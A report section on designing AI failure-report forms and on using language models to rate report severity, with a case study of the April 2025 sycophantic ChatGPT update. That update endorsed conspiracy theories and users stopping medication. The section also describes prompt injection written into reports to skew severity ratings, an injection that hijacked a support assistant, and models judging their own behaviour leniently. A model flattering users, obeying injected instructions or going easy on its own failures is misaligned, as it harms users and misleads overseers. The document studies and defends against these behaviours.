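The questions on a form also affect which dangerous failures a developer hears about. In drug trials, people mention far more problems when given a list of possible ones than when asked an open question. But a list can name only the dangers its designers thought of. Reporters also sometimes tick "no harm" and then describe a serious injury in their own words. The evidence therefore favours fixed questions for prompting people to mention an event, and free text for recognising how bad it was. There is less evidence on which is better for discovering a new kind of danger.

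### Prompting people to mention an event

Patients are often the only people who know about a side effect such as nausea, so researchers have compared ways of asking about side effects since the 1960s. *Eliciting adverse effects data from participants in clinical trials* (Allen, Chandler and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 33 of these comparisons. In one, Bent and colleagues (2006) randomly assigned 214 men with enlarged prostates to three groups. The first group answered the question "Did you have any significant medical problem since the last study visit?" The second answered a question about problems that had limited their usual activities for more than a day. The third ticked symptoms on a list of 53.

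The men with the checklist reported 238 events, compared with 11 and 14 in the other two groups. Two other randomised comparisons, by Ciccolunghi and Chaudri (1975) and Spilker and Kessler (1987), had similar but less extreme results.

| Study | People | Reported at least one event: open question | Reported at least one event: checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bent and colleagues | 214 men in a drug trial | 14% and 13% | 77% |
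| Ciccolunghi and Chaudri | 416 employees of a research company | 41% and 36% | 89% |
| Spilker and Kessler | 298 people outside a drug trial | 80% | 93% |

Ciccolunghi and Chaudri tested two blank forms, one with three lines to write on and one with ten. People did not report more symptoms on the longer form, so a bigger text box probably won't help a developer much either.

In comparisons between separate groups, the checklist raised the share of people reporting something by 12 to 64 percentage points. Allen and colleagues call these figures risk ratios, but the counts in their tables show they are differences.

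More reported events do not necessarily mean more danger. All the men in Bent's study had taken a placebo for the previous month, so the trial drug can't have caused any of the 238 events. The first group was also asked only about "significant" problems, while the checklist covered any symptom, so some of the gap comes from the open question's higher threshold.

Ten studies compared the severity of events that the same people reported in answer to an open question and on a checklist. In six of them, the events from the open question tended to be more severe or more bothersome. But a checklist can still find more of the severe events, even if its events are milder on average, because it finds so many more overall. In a 1992 study of psychiatric patients by Rabkin and colleagues, 61% of the events rated severe or very severe came from the checklist. In a study of 415 people with migraine, 31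 rated a side effect as severe on the checklist after not mentioning it when asked openly.

People are especially likely to leave out embarrassing problems. Among 119 patients taking antidepressants, 6% mentioned sexual side effects in answer to an open question and 41% reported them on a rating scale. Checklists may also miss some of these problems. In a trial of another antidepressant, 36% of the patients who described sexual problems in an interview had not reported them on an earlier checklist. A user who has become dependent on a chatbot, or who followed its advice and now feels foolish, may be just as reluctant to report it.

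The study whose subject is closest to the worst chatbot failures examined self-harm among adolescents with depression. Partway through the trial, Brent and colleagues stopped relying on what patients volunteered and began asking about self-harm every week with a standard rating scale.

| Event | Patients who volunteered it (of 181) | Patients found by weekly questions (of 153) |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal events | 8.8% | 20.9% |
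| Self-injury without suicidal intent | 2.2% | 17.6% |
| Suicide attempts | 3.9% | 6.5% |

The difference in suicide attempts could be due to chance, but the other differences are too large for that. So the weekly questions mostly revealed events short of an attempt, when someone can still intervene. The two groups joined the trial at different times, and other things may have changed between them.

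None of the studies included a way to check whether the extra events were real. A list may suggest problems to people who would not otherwise have thought they had any. Allen and colleagues found no evidence of this, but they couldn't rule it out without an independent record.

*Questions Used to Elicit Patient-Reported Adverse Events* describes a survey of former hospital patients with mildly reassuring results. Specific questions about four areas of care produced 613 reports, and reviewers accepted 88% of them as adverse events. Questions about 11 symptoms and conditions produced 344 reports, of which reviewers accepted 87%. But the reviewers worked from what patients told them, so they could have accepted a mistaken but convincing account.

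### Recognising danger in a report

Even when somebody reports a serious event, the severity field may hide it. In *Revealing the hidden harms in end-of-life care*, Hope, Bowers and colleagues (2026) studied incidents involving injectable medicines for dying patients in England and Wales, mostly in the patients' own homes. Using a keyword search, they found 20,958 reports that staff had filed as "no harm" over five years. They took a random sample of 1,000, kept the 388 relevant reports, and rated the harm again from the written accounts, using Cooper and colleagues' definitions.

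They found harm in 107 of the 388, or 28%. The harm was low in 94 cases and moderate in 12. In the remaining case the incident had hastened a death, although the report's severity field was marked "no harm". A nurse had injected 15 mg of an antipsychotic instead of the prescribed 1.5 mg, realised the mistake four hours later, and then learned that the patient had died.

One such death in a sample of 1,000 suggests about 21 among all 20,958 reports, but because this estimate rests on a single case, the true number could be anywhere from one to more than a hundred. A developer who never reads reports in the lowest category would miss all of these deaths.

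Some of the disagreement arose because Hope and colleagues counted psychological harm, which the national definitions at the time did not mention. But only 11 of the 107 reports described psychological harm alone, so this explains few of the changes. Other reporters described patients waiting a long time for pain relief and apparently did not consider that harm. Some justified a mistake, for example by noting that an out-of-date medicine had still worked. Two of the researchers independently rated a share of the reports, and their kappa for severity was 0.79, so the new ratings were more than one person's opinion.

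The study can't show how often a written account would lower a rating, because the researchers read only reports already in the lowest category. They may also have missed some harm, because they would have had no reason to raise a rating if a short account left out an injury. The accounts that led to a higher rating tended to be longer and to include more detail about the patient and family, while many of the others briefly described a missing ampoule or a paperwork error.

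Software can do some of this reading. *Risk assessment of civil aviation cabin safety incidents* describes programs that sort aviation accident reports and pick out the causes. Hope and colleagues cite a comparison with hospital risk managers in which an AI system classified incidents with 90% accuracy.

Accuracy is a poor measure for rare dangers, for the same reason that percent agreement is. Suppose 20 of 10,000 reports describe something dangerous. A program that flags nothing is 99.8% accurate. One that catches 18 of the 20 but also flags 5% of the other reports is only 95% accurate, yet it is far more useful, because staff would have to read 517 reports instead of 10,000 to find those 18.

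### Discovering a danger that nobody has listed

Lists may discourage people from mentioning anything that isn't on them. In a 1974 study by Huskisson and Wojtulewski, 30 patients with rheumatic disease received a checklist of side effects and 30 did not. The checklist group reported the listed effects more often but reported fewer unlisted ones. The study was small, and the researchers assigned the methods by clinic rather than by patient, so differences between the clinics may explain some of the result.

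The instructions, like the list, can lead people to leave things out. Rabkin and colleagues suspected that the phrase introducing their open question had made patients think they weren't being asked about mood or memory. A chatbot form headed "Report a technical problem" might similarly discourage someone from reporting that a conversation frightened them.

A broad list may find more problems than a list of known ones. Greenhill and colleagues questioned 59 children taking psychiatric drugs, and their parents, in three stages. An open question produced 48 events. A list of the known side effects of each child's drug added 16, and a review of every part of the body then added 129. The review found 19 of the 37 events that clinicians considered relevant to treatment. By analogy, a developer might learn more by asking about consequences, such as effects on health, money, work and relationships,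 than by listing the failures it already knows its model has.

Who writes the list of fields also matters. AHRQ publishes the Common Formats, a standard set of fields that American hospitals use to share safety reports. The fields were written mainly with clinicians in mind. In *Implementation, evaluation, and recommendations for extension of AHRQ Common Formats*, Collins, Couture and colleagues (2018) tried to match every item in MySafeCare, a reporting system for patients and their families at a Boston hospital, to a field in the Common Formats.

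| | Common Formats 1.2 | Common Formats 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| MySafeCare items with a match | 30% | 22% |
| Partial match | 11% | 8% |
| No match | 58% | 69% |

The missing items included "nobody has asked me if I am in pain", staff not washing their hands, and patients feeling that staff were ignoring their needs. Version 2.0 also had no way to record that a report was anonymous or came from a relative. More fields would not have solved the problem, because version 1.2 already had 189 fields that MySafeCare lacked.

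Collins and colleagues compared two forms, not a sample of patients' reports, so the percentages don't show how many real concerns a hospital would lose. MySafeCare is also mostly a menu, developed by testing designs with users, so the comparison is evidence that a menu written for one group fits another badly, not that free text works better than menus. Both versions of the Common Formats have a field for a description in the reporter's own words, where a patient could still describe a worry about handwashing. But a hospital could not count how many patients had the same worry unless somebody read and coded the descriptions.

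In the United States, the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) collects voluntary reports, including written accounts, from pilots, air traffic controllers and others. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025) name ASRS as one of the models for their proposed system of public reports about AI. They say it is widely understood in fields such as aviation that reports contain information that might otherwise remain unknown. They don't say how many hazards came from the narratives and how many from fixed fields, so the example supports collecting reports in general more than it supports free text.

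*Natural language processing for aviation safety* is more relevant to the question, although it covers Spanish and British reports rather than ASRS reports. Its researchers used software to group similar reports of aircraft that had come too close to each other and find common themes, such as excessive workload and pilots not following procedures. These patterns are useful, but aviation specialists already knew about both, so finding them doesn't show that the method can discover a new hazard.

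The history of one vaccine side effect suggests that fixed fields and free text are most useful together. Dai and colleagues describe how doctors noticed individual cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after COVID-19 vaccination. Researchers later analysed reports in the American vaccine safety database and found that the extra risk was limited to younger men. Doctors noticed the first cases without a "myocarditis" box on a form, but researchers needed each patient's age and sex to find out who was at risk.

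### The flattering ChatGPT update of April 2025

Ratings and written comments can give opposite impressions of the same behaviour, as OpenAI learned when it released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and had also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main training signal that had limited sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement).

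Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and so did an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version while others kept the old one. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that users preferred the new version's answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. The company had no sycophancy test in its release process, and it decided to trust the users' positive response over the testers' unease.

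The release began on 24 April and finished the next day. Complaints started almost at once. One user mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Dai and colleagues describe public posts in which ChatGPT endorsed conspiracy theories and a flat Earth, and say that it encouraged users to stop taking their medications. Other users complained that it had become worse at quantitative tasks. Some of the examples were jokes or deliberate attempts to provoke a bad answer.

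OpenAI does not quote the feedback it received. It says it monitored early use and internal signals, including user feedback, for two days, and that by Sunday the model was clearly not behaving as intended. Late that night, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

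Free-text complaints revealed a problem that the ratings missed, but the two collected different information. A thumbs-up records whether someone liked an answer, and many people evidently did like the flattery. A fixed question such as "Did ChatGPT encourage you to do anything risky?" might have detected the problem during the A/B test, but OpenAI doesn't mention one in its account. The complaints also came after the release, when far more people were using the model.

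Dai and colleagues suggest that publicity also helped, because likes and reposts worked as an informal count that let OpenAI see that many users agreed. They contrast this with long Reddit posts about people who had developed "spiritual delusions" while using ChatGPT, which drew no similar public response. They acknowledge that restoring an old version was also much easier than fixing the causes of a delusion.

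An earlier warning had come in messages of praise rather than complaints. In March 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, people emailed Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other leaders about incredible conversations with ChatGPT. They wrote that it understood them as no person ever had and was revealing the mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to look into the matter, and OpenAI's strategy chief later said the emails had drawn the company's attention to a new behaviour.

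These users were happy with ChatGPT, so a person had to read what they wrote to see that something was wrong. At the time, OpenAI's investigators were looking for known problems such as fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, not for signs of psychological distress.

Yet noticing the emails did not prevent the April release. When OpenAI withdrew that update, it went back to a late-March version that Altman also considered too sycophantic.

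### A menu and a text box for Report C

Suppose the user in Report C has to choose from ten options: wrong information, ignored instructions, unnecessary refusal, tone or style, hateful content, sexual content, violence or self-harm, privacy, lost money or data, and something else. The user thinks the chatbot is too agreeable, so "tone or style" is a sensible choice. If the form has only a text box instead, the user writes "agrees with everything".

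| What staff receive | What they can learn | What they lose |
|---|---|---|
| Menu only: "tone or style" | How many other users chose the same option | Whether the chatbot was rude, dull or too agreeable, and any sign of danger |
| Text only: "agrees with everything" | That the problem is agreement | The medication, and an easy way to count similar complaints |
| Text, plus "yes" to "Did anyone act on what the AI said?" | That the agreement may have had consequences | What the person did |
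| All of these, plus the transcript | That the chatbot endorsed stopping insulin | Whether the user is safe now |

The free text is slightly better for recognising the danger, because a reader who has seen other cases of sycophancy might open the transcript. But searching the complaints for "insulin" would miss this one, and so would a classifier that reads only the user's comment.

Adding an eleventh option, "encouraged something risky", would help only if the user thought the decision was risky. The question about acting on advice doesn't depend on that judgment, because users only have to report what they did.

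### Combining fixed questions with an open account

A mixed form, like FLARE-AI or the sample form above, has a few factual questions and a box for the user's own account. The developer can add one or two follow-up questions that depend on the answers. For example, the developer could ask, "Have you changed how you take any medicine since this conversation?" only if the account or the transcript mentions a medicine.

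The sample form starts with a list of harms, which should remind people of known ones but, given Huskisson's result, may also discourage them from mentioning others. In several of the drug studies, people answered the open question first so that the list could not influence their answers. That order is probably better for discovering new dangers, as long as users don't stop after filling in the text box.

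Free text has some of the same privacy risks as a transcript, and software that removes names will not catch every identifying detail. Follow-up questions have a separate drawback, because a user who is asked about medicine learns that a person or program has searched the conversation for health information. Hope and colleagues raise a similar concern about what happens to sensitive safety reports when staff submit them to language models.

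Free-text reports also take time to read. In Greenhill's study, 74% of clinicians thought the full review of the body took too long, although most parents thought its length was right. At the earlier figure of 1.2 million reports a week, spending an extra 30 seconds reading each free-text account would take 250 people working full time.

Staff could instead read every account that a factual answer or a classifier marks as possibly dangerous, plus a random 1% of all reports. The weekly random sample would contain 12,000 reports and take 400 hours to read at two minutes each. If a new kind of failure causes one report in 1,000, the sample should include about 12 examples. If it causes one in 100,000, about 12 users will report it that week, but the sample has only an 11% chance of including any of their reports. Random reading is therefore good for finding new problems that are fairly common,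 but it will usually miss the rarest ones.

### A trial on AI failure reports

The drug trials asked about symptoms that people could feel, so their results may not hold for AI failures. Finding out which format works for AI failures requires testing the formats on them. In June 2025, Dai and colleagues still listed as an open research question how a form's format affects the harms people report.

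A large developer could run the trial on its own report button. Each person who taps the button would get one of four forms at random: a menu, a text box, a text box followed by factual questions, or the same questions followed by the text box. All four would ask for permission to read the conversation. The researchers would count everyone who opened a form, including those who gave up, because a form that reveals more dangerous behaviour per report may still reveal less overall if few people finish it.

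The trial needs a separate measure for each task:

- For prompting, count the confirmed dangerous failures per 1,000 people who open each form. Random assignment should make such failures equally common in all four groups beforehand, so a large difference would probably come from the form.
- For recognition, have triage staff mark reports as dangerous or not from the form alone. Other raters, who don't know which form the user saw, then read the transcript and contact the user where possible. The result is the share of truly dangerous reports that the triage staff marked.
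- For discovery, give analysts the same number of hours with the reports from each form and ask them to list dangerous failures that the codebook doesn't cover. A panel that doesn't know which form each one came from decides which are really new.

The trial has to be large enough to compare recognition rates. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement in recognition from 50% to 65% between two forms, the researchers would need about 170 dangerous reports per form. If one report in 100 is dangerous, that means 17,000 reports per form, or 68,000 for all four forms. Reading that many transcripts would take about 2,300 hours, which is feasible for a company that receives a million reports a week. During the trial, raters should pass any urgent case to the safety team as soon as they see it.

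The developer would find it much harder to tell which form is better at revealing dangers that nobody had thought to ask about. Analysts might find three new kinds of danger with one form and five with another, and that difference could easily be chance. The developer would probably have to repeat the trial on several products, or share results with other developers, to find out.

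## Can language models assign the severity labels?

Language models can read every report a developer receives, and in small tests they have agreed with experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other. But those tests used news stories, security reports and counselling dialogues, not complaints from chatbot users, and they provide little evidence about whether a model would catch the few reports that matter most. A developer can reasonably have a model rate every report if people read the ones it rates severe and keep checking samples of the rest.

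### How a model rates a report

Mylius's tool for the MIT AI Incident Tracker makes two requests to a model for each incident. In the first, the model summarises the articles and lists the harms. In the second, it rates the severity of each harm using only that list. Mylius kept the articles' commentary out of the second request because it had contributed to wrong ratings. The tool also stores a short justification for every rating so people can trace mistakes.

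A developer could combine this design with the quotation rule that Allmendinger and colleagues gave their coders. For Report C, it would work like this:

1. The model receives the report, the transcript and the codebook, and copies out the passages that bear on severity. Here they are the user's plan to stop taking insulin and the chatbot's reply endorsing it.
2. A second request contains only those passages and the codebook. The model rates actual and potential harm separately, answers "unknown" where no passage supports a level, and names the passage behind each rating. Actual harm is unknown and potential harm is critical.
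3. An ordinary program checks that each passage appears word for word in the report or transcript, and rejects the label if it doesn't.
4. A person takes over if the program rejected a label, if repeated runs gave different levels, if the case is close to a boundary, or if either rating is severe or critical.

The program in step 3 catches invented evidence, but it can't check whether a genuine passage justifies the label or whether the model left out an important passage in step 1.

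### Tests on AI incidents

The most direct test of severity ratings is a pilot in MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026). Two experts independently rated ten incidents for ten types of harm, which gave 100 pairs of severity ratings. They then discussed their differences and settled on consensus labels. Eight models rated the same incidents using the same instructions.

The experts' weighted kappa with each other was only 0.31. Several models matched or beat that figure when MIT compared them with the consensus, most clearly Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemma 3 27B and Kimi K2.5. However, the comparison favours the models, because the discussion had presumably removed some of the experts' individual mistakes from the consensus.

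It is possible to estimate how large this advantage is. If two raters are equally strict on average, weighted kappa with quadratic weights is:

weighted kappa = 2 × covariance / (variance of first rater + variance of second rater)

If each expert's ratings have a variance of 1, their covariance is 0.31. We also assume that the experts' errors are independent. If the consensus were the average of their ratings, its variance would be 0.655, and a third expert of equal skill would score 0.62 / 1.655 = 0.37 against it. If the experts always reached the right answer through discussion, the third expert would score 0.62 / 1.31 = 0.47. A model that scores 0.33 against the consensus therefore beats the published baseline but may be worse than either expert.

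MIT also ran each model three times per incident to see whether its answers changed. Averaged over the pilot's five classification schemes, Claude Opus 4.6 was consistent 94% of the time and Haiku 4.5 was consistent 69% of the time. Haiku was the least consistent model overall even though it was among the best on severity, which is a good reason not to rely on a single run.

On another scheme, the risk levels of the EU's AI Act, four of the models agreed with the experts less than chance would predict. MIT had Opus 4.6 read the models' explanations and propose five clarifications to the instructions. With all five, Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the experts' agreement on every scheme. But MIT tested the new instructions on the ten incidents they were based on, so the improvement may not carry over to others. MIT plans to hold back some incidents in future.

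Earlier spot checks by Mylius suggested that about 20% of the tracker's severity ratings were one or two levels away from a human's, and that some were much further away where the original reports were sparse or inconsistent.

Mengesha and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Haiku decide whether incidents matched a precise question, not how severe they were. One question was whether an autonomous vehicle had caused injury or property damage. Three people made the same judgments for vehicles, and four did so for chatbots and self-harm. For vehicles, the mean kappa was 0.69 between the model and a person, compared with 0.56 between two people. For chatbots, it was 0.81 between the model and a person and 0.68 between two people.

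Those scores combine two judgements, whether the right kind of system or person was involved and whether the harmful event happened. On the second judgement alone, the model did much worse than people for vehicles, with a kappa of 0.51 against 0.80. The researchers call the exercise a sanity check because it used one model, one run and a handful of raters. One model-human pair had a kappa of 1.0, possibly because the person had seen the model's labels.

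The same model also estimated how many harms each incident involved. For the 12 database entries on chatbots and self-harm in 2025, its estimates totaled between 10,014 and 110,025 harms. Nearly all of these came from two entries about general patterns, one of them based on OpenAI's statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts. The researchers found this by reading the entries, which nobody would do in a system that only displays totals.

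Allmendinger and colleagues report the highest agreement. They had Claude Opus 5.5 code all 9,001 of their incidents, and its kappa against a human coder on 100 of them was 0.92. Claude Sonnet 5.5 separately coded a 10% sample. Over three runs, kappa between the two models was 0.88 to 0.90 for the type of risk, but 0.66 to 0.84 for which organisation had deployed the system. None of the labels was a severity level. A coder can often find the company's name in an article, but has to judge whether the harm is "moderate" under a particular codebook.

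### Tests on reports and conversations

Bug bounty reports resemble user complaints more than news articles do, because the person who found the problem writes them. In *Narratives Mislead* (2026), eight models rated the severity of such reports after seeing a few worked examples. No model correctly labelled more than one of the 25 reports that should have been rated "low", and seven of the eight rated too many reports "high". Older word-counting programs instead rated most reports "medium" and never correctly identified a critical one.

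A model that rates severity too high is safer than one that rates it too low, but staff still have to read what it flags. If it rates nearly every minor complaint a level or two too high, the severe label no longer saves them time.

*MHSafeEval* (2026) covers psychological harm, which people also find hard to grade. A model scored 100 counselling dialogues from 1 to 5 for severity, and two experts judged each one harmful or not. With scores of 2 or more counted as harmful, the model flagged over 91% of the dialogues that the experts considered harmful, so it might be useful for an initial screen. Percent agreement was 78% to 87%, but kappa was only 0.33 to 0.39. The experts didn't rate severity, so the test doesn't show whether the model can tell a 3 from a 5.

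| Test | Material | What the models labelled | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT | 10 AI incidents, 8 models, 2 experts | Severity of ten types of harm | Several models at or above the experts' weighted kappa of 0.31 |
| Mylius | Spot checks of AI incidents | Severity | About 20% of incidents off by one or two levels |
| Mengesha and colleagues | AI incidents on two topics, 1 model, 3 or 4 people | Whether the incident matched a question | Mean kappa 0.69 and 0.81; between people, 0.56 and 0.68 |
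| Allmendinger and colleagues | 100 AI incidents, 1 human coder | Type of risk and parties involved | Kappa 0.92 |
| *Narratives Mislead* | Bug bounty reports, 8 models | Severity | At most 1 of 25 low reports recognised |
| *MHSafeEval* | 100 counselling dialogues, 2 experts | Harmful or not, from a severity score | Kappa 0.33 to 0.39 |

### Why average agreement is not enough

A model can have a high kappa and still mislabel every severe or critical report. Suppose experts rate 1,000 reports as 600 negligible, 250 minor, 130 moderate, 15 severe and 5 critical. A model matches them on the 980 negligible, minor and moderate reports but calls the other 20 "minor". Its kappa is 0.96 and its weighted kappa is 0.91, both "almost perfect" on Landis and Koch's scale. MIT's pilot covered only ten incidents, so it could hardly have revealed such a problem.

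Real tests have similar problems. In *From Description to Score* (2025), models answered the questions that make up a CVSS score. On one question, 83% of the software flaws had the same answer, and the best model beat the baseline by less than 1%, so its high accuracy there is little evidence of skill.

Some researchers avoid this problem by testing on equal numbers of reports from each severity level. *Bug Severity Classification with Fine-Tuned Open LLMs* (2026) drew 5,000 reports for each of four levels from the bug tracker of Eclipse, a programming tool, although only 6.6% of the unique reports were trivial and 48.6% were major. A balanced sample shows how many reports of each level a model catches, but not how many of its severe labels would be right on the actual mix of reports. In the earlier example of raters who label 95% of reports correctly, most of the severe labels were wrong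 because only 2% of reports were severe. The Eclipse test was also flawed because 8% of its test reports had the same description as a report used in training.

News articles also contain more information than most complaints. Allmendinger's coders received every database record of an incident and the full text of the linked articles, while the user in Report C wrote three words. In *Narratives Mislead*, the hardest types of flaw were those whose severity depended on facts missing from the report, and Mylius's widest errors involved reports with little detail. A developer should therefore test a model on real user complaints, including very short ones, and count how often it assigns a severity level when the correct answer is "unknown".

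### When several models agree

Running several models and checking where they disagree seems a natural way to find doubtful cases. Lambros and Wilson (2026) did this in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, which compares real incidents with a list of top risks from OWASP, a software security organisation. Three models sorted 6,639 incidents into 20 risk categories or marked them as out of scope. Lambros and Wilson treated three matching votes as strong evidence, two as weaker evidence, and none as a sign of an ambiguous case.

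One reviewer then labelled 1,200 incidents and overruled the models' consensus on 553 of them. The share of correct labels ranged from 13% to 93% across categories. The reviewer was one of the paper's two authors, and a second person might have agreed with the models more often. Still, a developer who treated a majority vote as final could be wrong about nearly half of such cases.

Votes are weaker evidence than they look because models tend to make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two answers and measured how strongly their errors were correlated. The effective number of independent judges is:

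effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × average correlation)

The researchers made ten judges by giving each of five small models two styles of prompt. The judges had an average correlation of 0.21, which made the ten equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. For GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, the correlation was 0.56, which made the three equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Each of these three models was right more than 90% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

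The same thing happens on ordered scales, which are more like severity levels. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) used seven sets of essays, dialogues and answers that people had rated. On all seven, the models agreed with each other more than with the human labels. The paper also tested having a cheap model pass its doubtful cases to a stronger one. Even with the best possible threshold, this added at most 2.7 percentage points of accuracy over the best single model, because the second model was usually wrong on the same cases.

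Adding more models to a majority vote can make the result worse. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model chose the correct answer, but the models that were wrong tended to choose the same wrong answer.

Choosing models from different companies may help a little. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more shared errors among models from the same developer. But in the later tests by Hossain and colleagues, leading models from different companies were about as correlated as those from one company. Disagreement between models is therefore a good reason to have a person review a report, but agreement isn't a good enough reason to skip that review.

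### Instructions inside a report

Anyone who writes a report can include instructions to the model that will rate it, a technique called prompt injection. Experts surveyed by OWASP ranked it as the top risk for software built on language models. Allmendinger and colleagues describe an incident in April 2026 in which attackers used ordinary text messages to get Meta's AI support assistant to link other people's Instagram accounts to new email addresses, and then took over the accounts.

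A user could add a line to a report telling the model that labels it to rate it as critical, so that someone reads it sooner. An attacker who wants a flaw to stay open could tell the model to rate the report as negligible. An honest report may also contain hostile instructions, because a user whose agent was hijacked has to include the message that hijacked it. A filter that discarded every report with suspicious instructions would therefore discard some of the most important ones.

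The rating model should have no access to email, accounts or other tools, and the program that receives its answer should accept only the codebook's levels and quoted passages. With these limits, the worst result of a prompt injection (instructions to the model written into a report) is probably a wrong label. Staff can measure how often that happens by adding such instructions to copies of reports with settled labels and checking whether the ratings change.

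### When the model rates complaints about itself

A developer will probably want to use its own model, because it is cheap to run and keeps users' conversations inside the company. The model would then rate transcripts of its own behaviour. In *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026), models judged the same action differently when the context implied it was their own. The effect was largest for incorrect code and harmful actions on a computer, so it could affect a case like Report B.

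Hiding the author's name may reduce a model's bias toward its own work. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models score sets of story requirements that models had selected from a common list. The models gave higher scores to sets labelled as their own and lower scores to sets labelled as another model's, whether or not the labels were true. Without labels, the preference disappeared. But a chatbot transcript has a writing style that a model might recognise, which these sets lacked. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that models favoured their own work even when they applied written criteria, and more strongly when they recognised it.

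Some apparent favouritism may be poor judgement. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a model may approve its own wrong answer because the question is hard, and might approve another model's wrong answer just as readily. The paper therefore compares how a model judges its own errors with how it judges those of an equally capable model.

Under both explanations, a model assigning severity labels would miss the same report. If training has made a chatbot too agreeable, the same model may fail to flag the reply in Report C, and removing its name from the transcript won't help. A developer can check for this by having its own model and a similarly capable one from another company rate the same complaints, then comparing both sets of ratings with human ratings. If its own model misses more of the severe cases than the other model does, but only when the complaints are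 about itself, the developer should use a different model. For this test, the developer needs either users' permission to share transcripts or reports written for the purpose.

The company also has an interest in the result, and it chooses the model, the instructions and the threshold for sending a case to a person. Low ratings would be more credible if outsiders rated some of the reports.

### A safe division of work

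The model can rate every report and send any of them to a person, but it shouldn't be able to close a report or lower a rating that a person assigned. People should read every report that the model rates severe or critical in any run, along with other doubtful cases. If the only problem is a missing fact and the user has agreed to be contacted, the system can ask the user first.

If people reviewed 2% of 1.2 million weekly reports at two minutes each, the work would take 800 hours a week, or 20 full-time reviewers. If the model inflated ratings as the models in *Narratives Mislead* did, the developer could need several times as many reviewers. The developer should then correct the codebook or the instructions, because raising the threshold until the workload is manageable would keep severe cases from reviewers as well as mild ones.

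### Auditing the labels

The most important reports to audit are those the model rated low, because nobody else will read them. Auditing a random sample helps, but it can miss rare severe reports. If staff spend 100 hours reading 3,000 randomly chosen low-rated reports and find no severe ones, the true rate could still be as high as one in 1,000 at 95% confidence. Across 1.2 million reports a week, that rate would mean missing about 1,200 severe ones.

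Staff should therefore also oversample low-rated reports with warning signs, such as a mention of medicine or self-harm, or a high severity rating from the user, and weight the results as in the earlier double-rating example. They can also add known severe reports to the model's queue. If the model catches 60 out of 60, its miss rate on such reports is probably below 5%. This test doesn't measure how often the model misses kinds of danger that staff didn't think to include.

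Auditors should rate each report before they see the model's answer. Lambros and Wilson had their reviewer do this, and the reviewer's first label differed from the models' consensus about 75% of the time. After seeing the models' votes, the reviewer disagreed with the consensus in only 46% of cases, so the reviewer switched to the models' label for at least about 350 of the 1,200 incidents. The votes may have alerted the reviewer to something they had missed, or the reviewer may have deferred to the models. Investigating which happened requires a record of the first labels.

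At least two people should rate each report in the audit. Staff can then compare the model with each person the same way they compare the people with each other, which avoids the problem in MIT's pilot. Staff should also calculate the share of reports the model got right at each severity level. Balanced accuracy, which Lambros and Wilson used, is the average of those shares, so five critical reports count as much as 600 negligible ones. The model that missed all 20 dangerous reports in the earlier example would have a balanced accuracy of only 60%, despite its weighted kappa of 0.91.

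The audited reports can also serve as a permanent test set. Staff should rerun the test whenever the model, its instructions or the codebook changes, and record the versions of the model and instructions with each label, as they do for the codebook. If a new version misses a severe report that the old one caught, staff should keep using the old one until they know why.

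## How should labels decide what is examined first?

The order in which staff examine reports should depend on how much harm a delay would add. The severity label alone is a poor guide to this. A death last month is critical, but reading the report tonight can only protect other people, whereas a prompt response can still help a user who may stop taking insulin tomorrow.

### What makes a report urgent

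Spread matters because each day of delay does more damage when a failure affects a thousand people a day than when it affects one. Ongoing or imminent harm is more urgent than harm that has ended.

A report can have a deadline if the harm is reversible only for a limited time. If the customer in Report B had no backup, the files might still be recoverable until the storage provider overwrites them, perhaps within a week.

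Confidence is harder to use. A doubtful report should keep its place in the queue, because one question to the user may settle whether it describes a disaster or a misunderstanding. When confidence is low, staff should begin by finding out more.

### Multiplying the levels

The simplest way to combine these factors is to number each factor's levels and multiply the numbers. Suppose a developer scores potential severity from 1 to 5, and spread and confidence from 1 to 3. Ten other customers have reported the same deletion described in Report B.

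| Report | Potential severity | Spread | Confidence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: wrong dose | 4 | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| B: deleted files | 3 | 3 | 3 | 27 |
| C: stopped medication | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

The possible death comes last, largely because nobody knows much about it. The order also depends on how the developer numbers the severity levels. If each level's number were ten times the one below it, from 1 to 10,000, the scores would be 2,000 for A, 900 for B and 10,000 for C. This would reverse the order even though the raters' labels stayed the same.

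Multiplication works when the factors are real quantities. For example, the number of people affected times the average days lost per person gives the total days lost. Severity levels are only ranks, so multiplying them doesn't measure anything.

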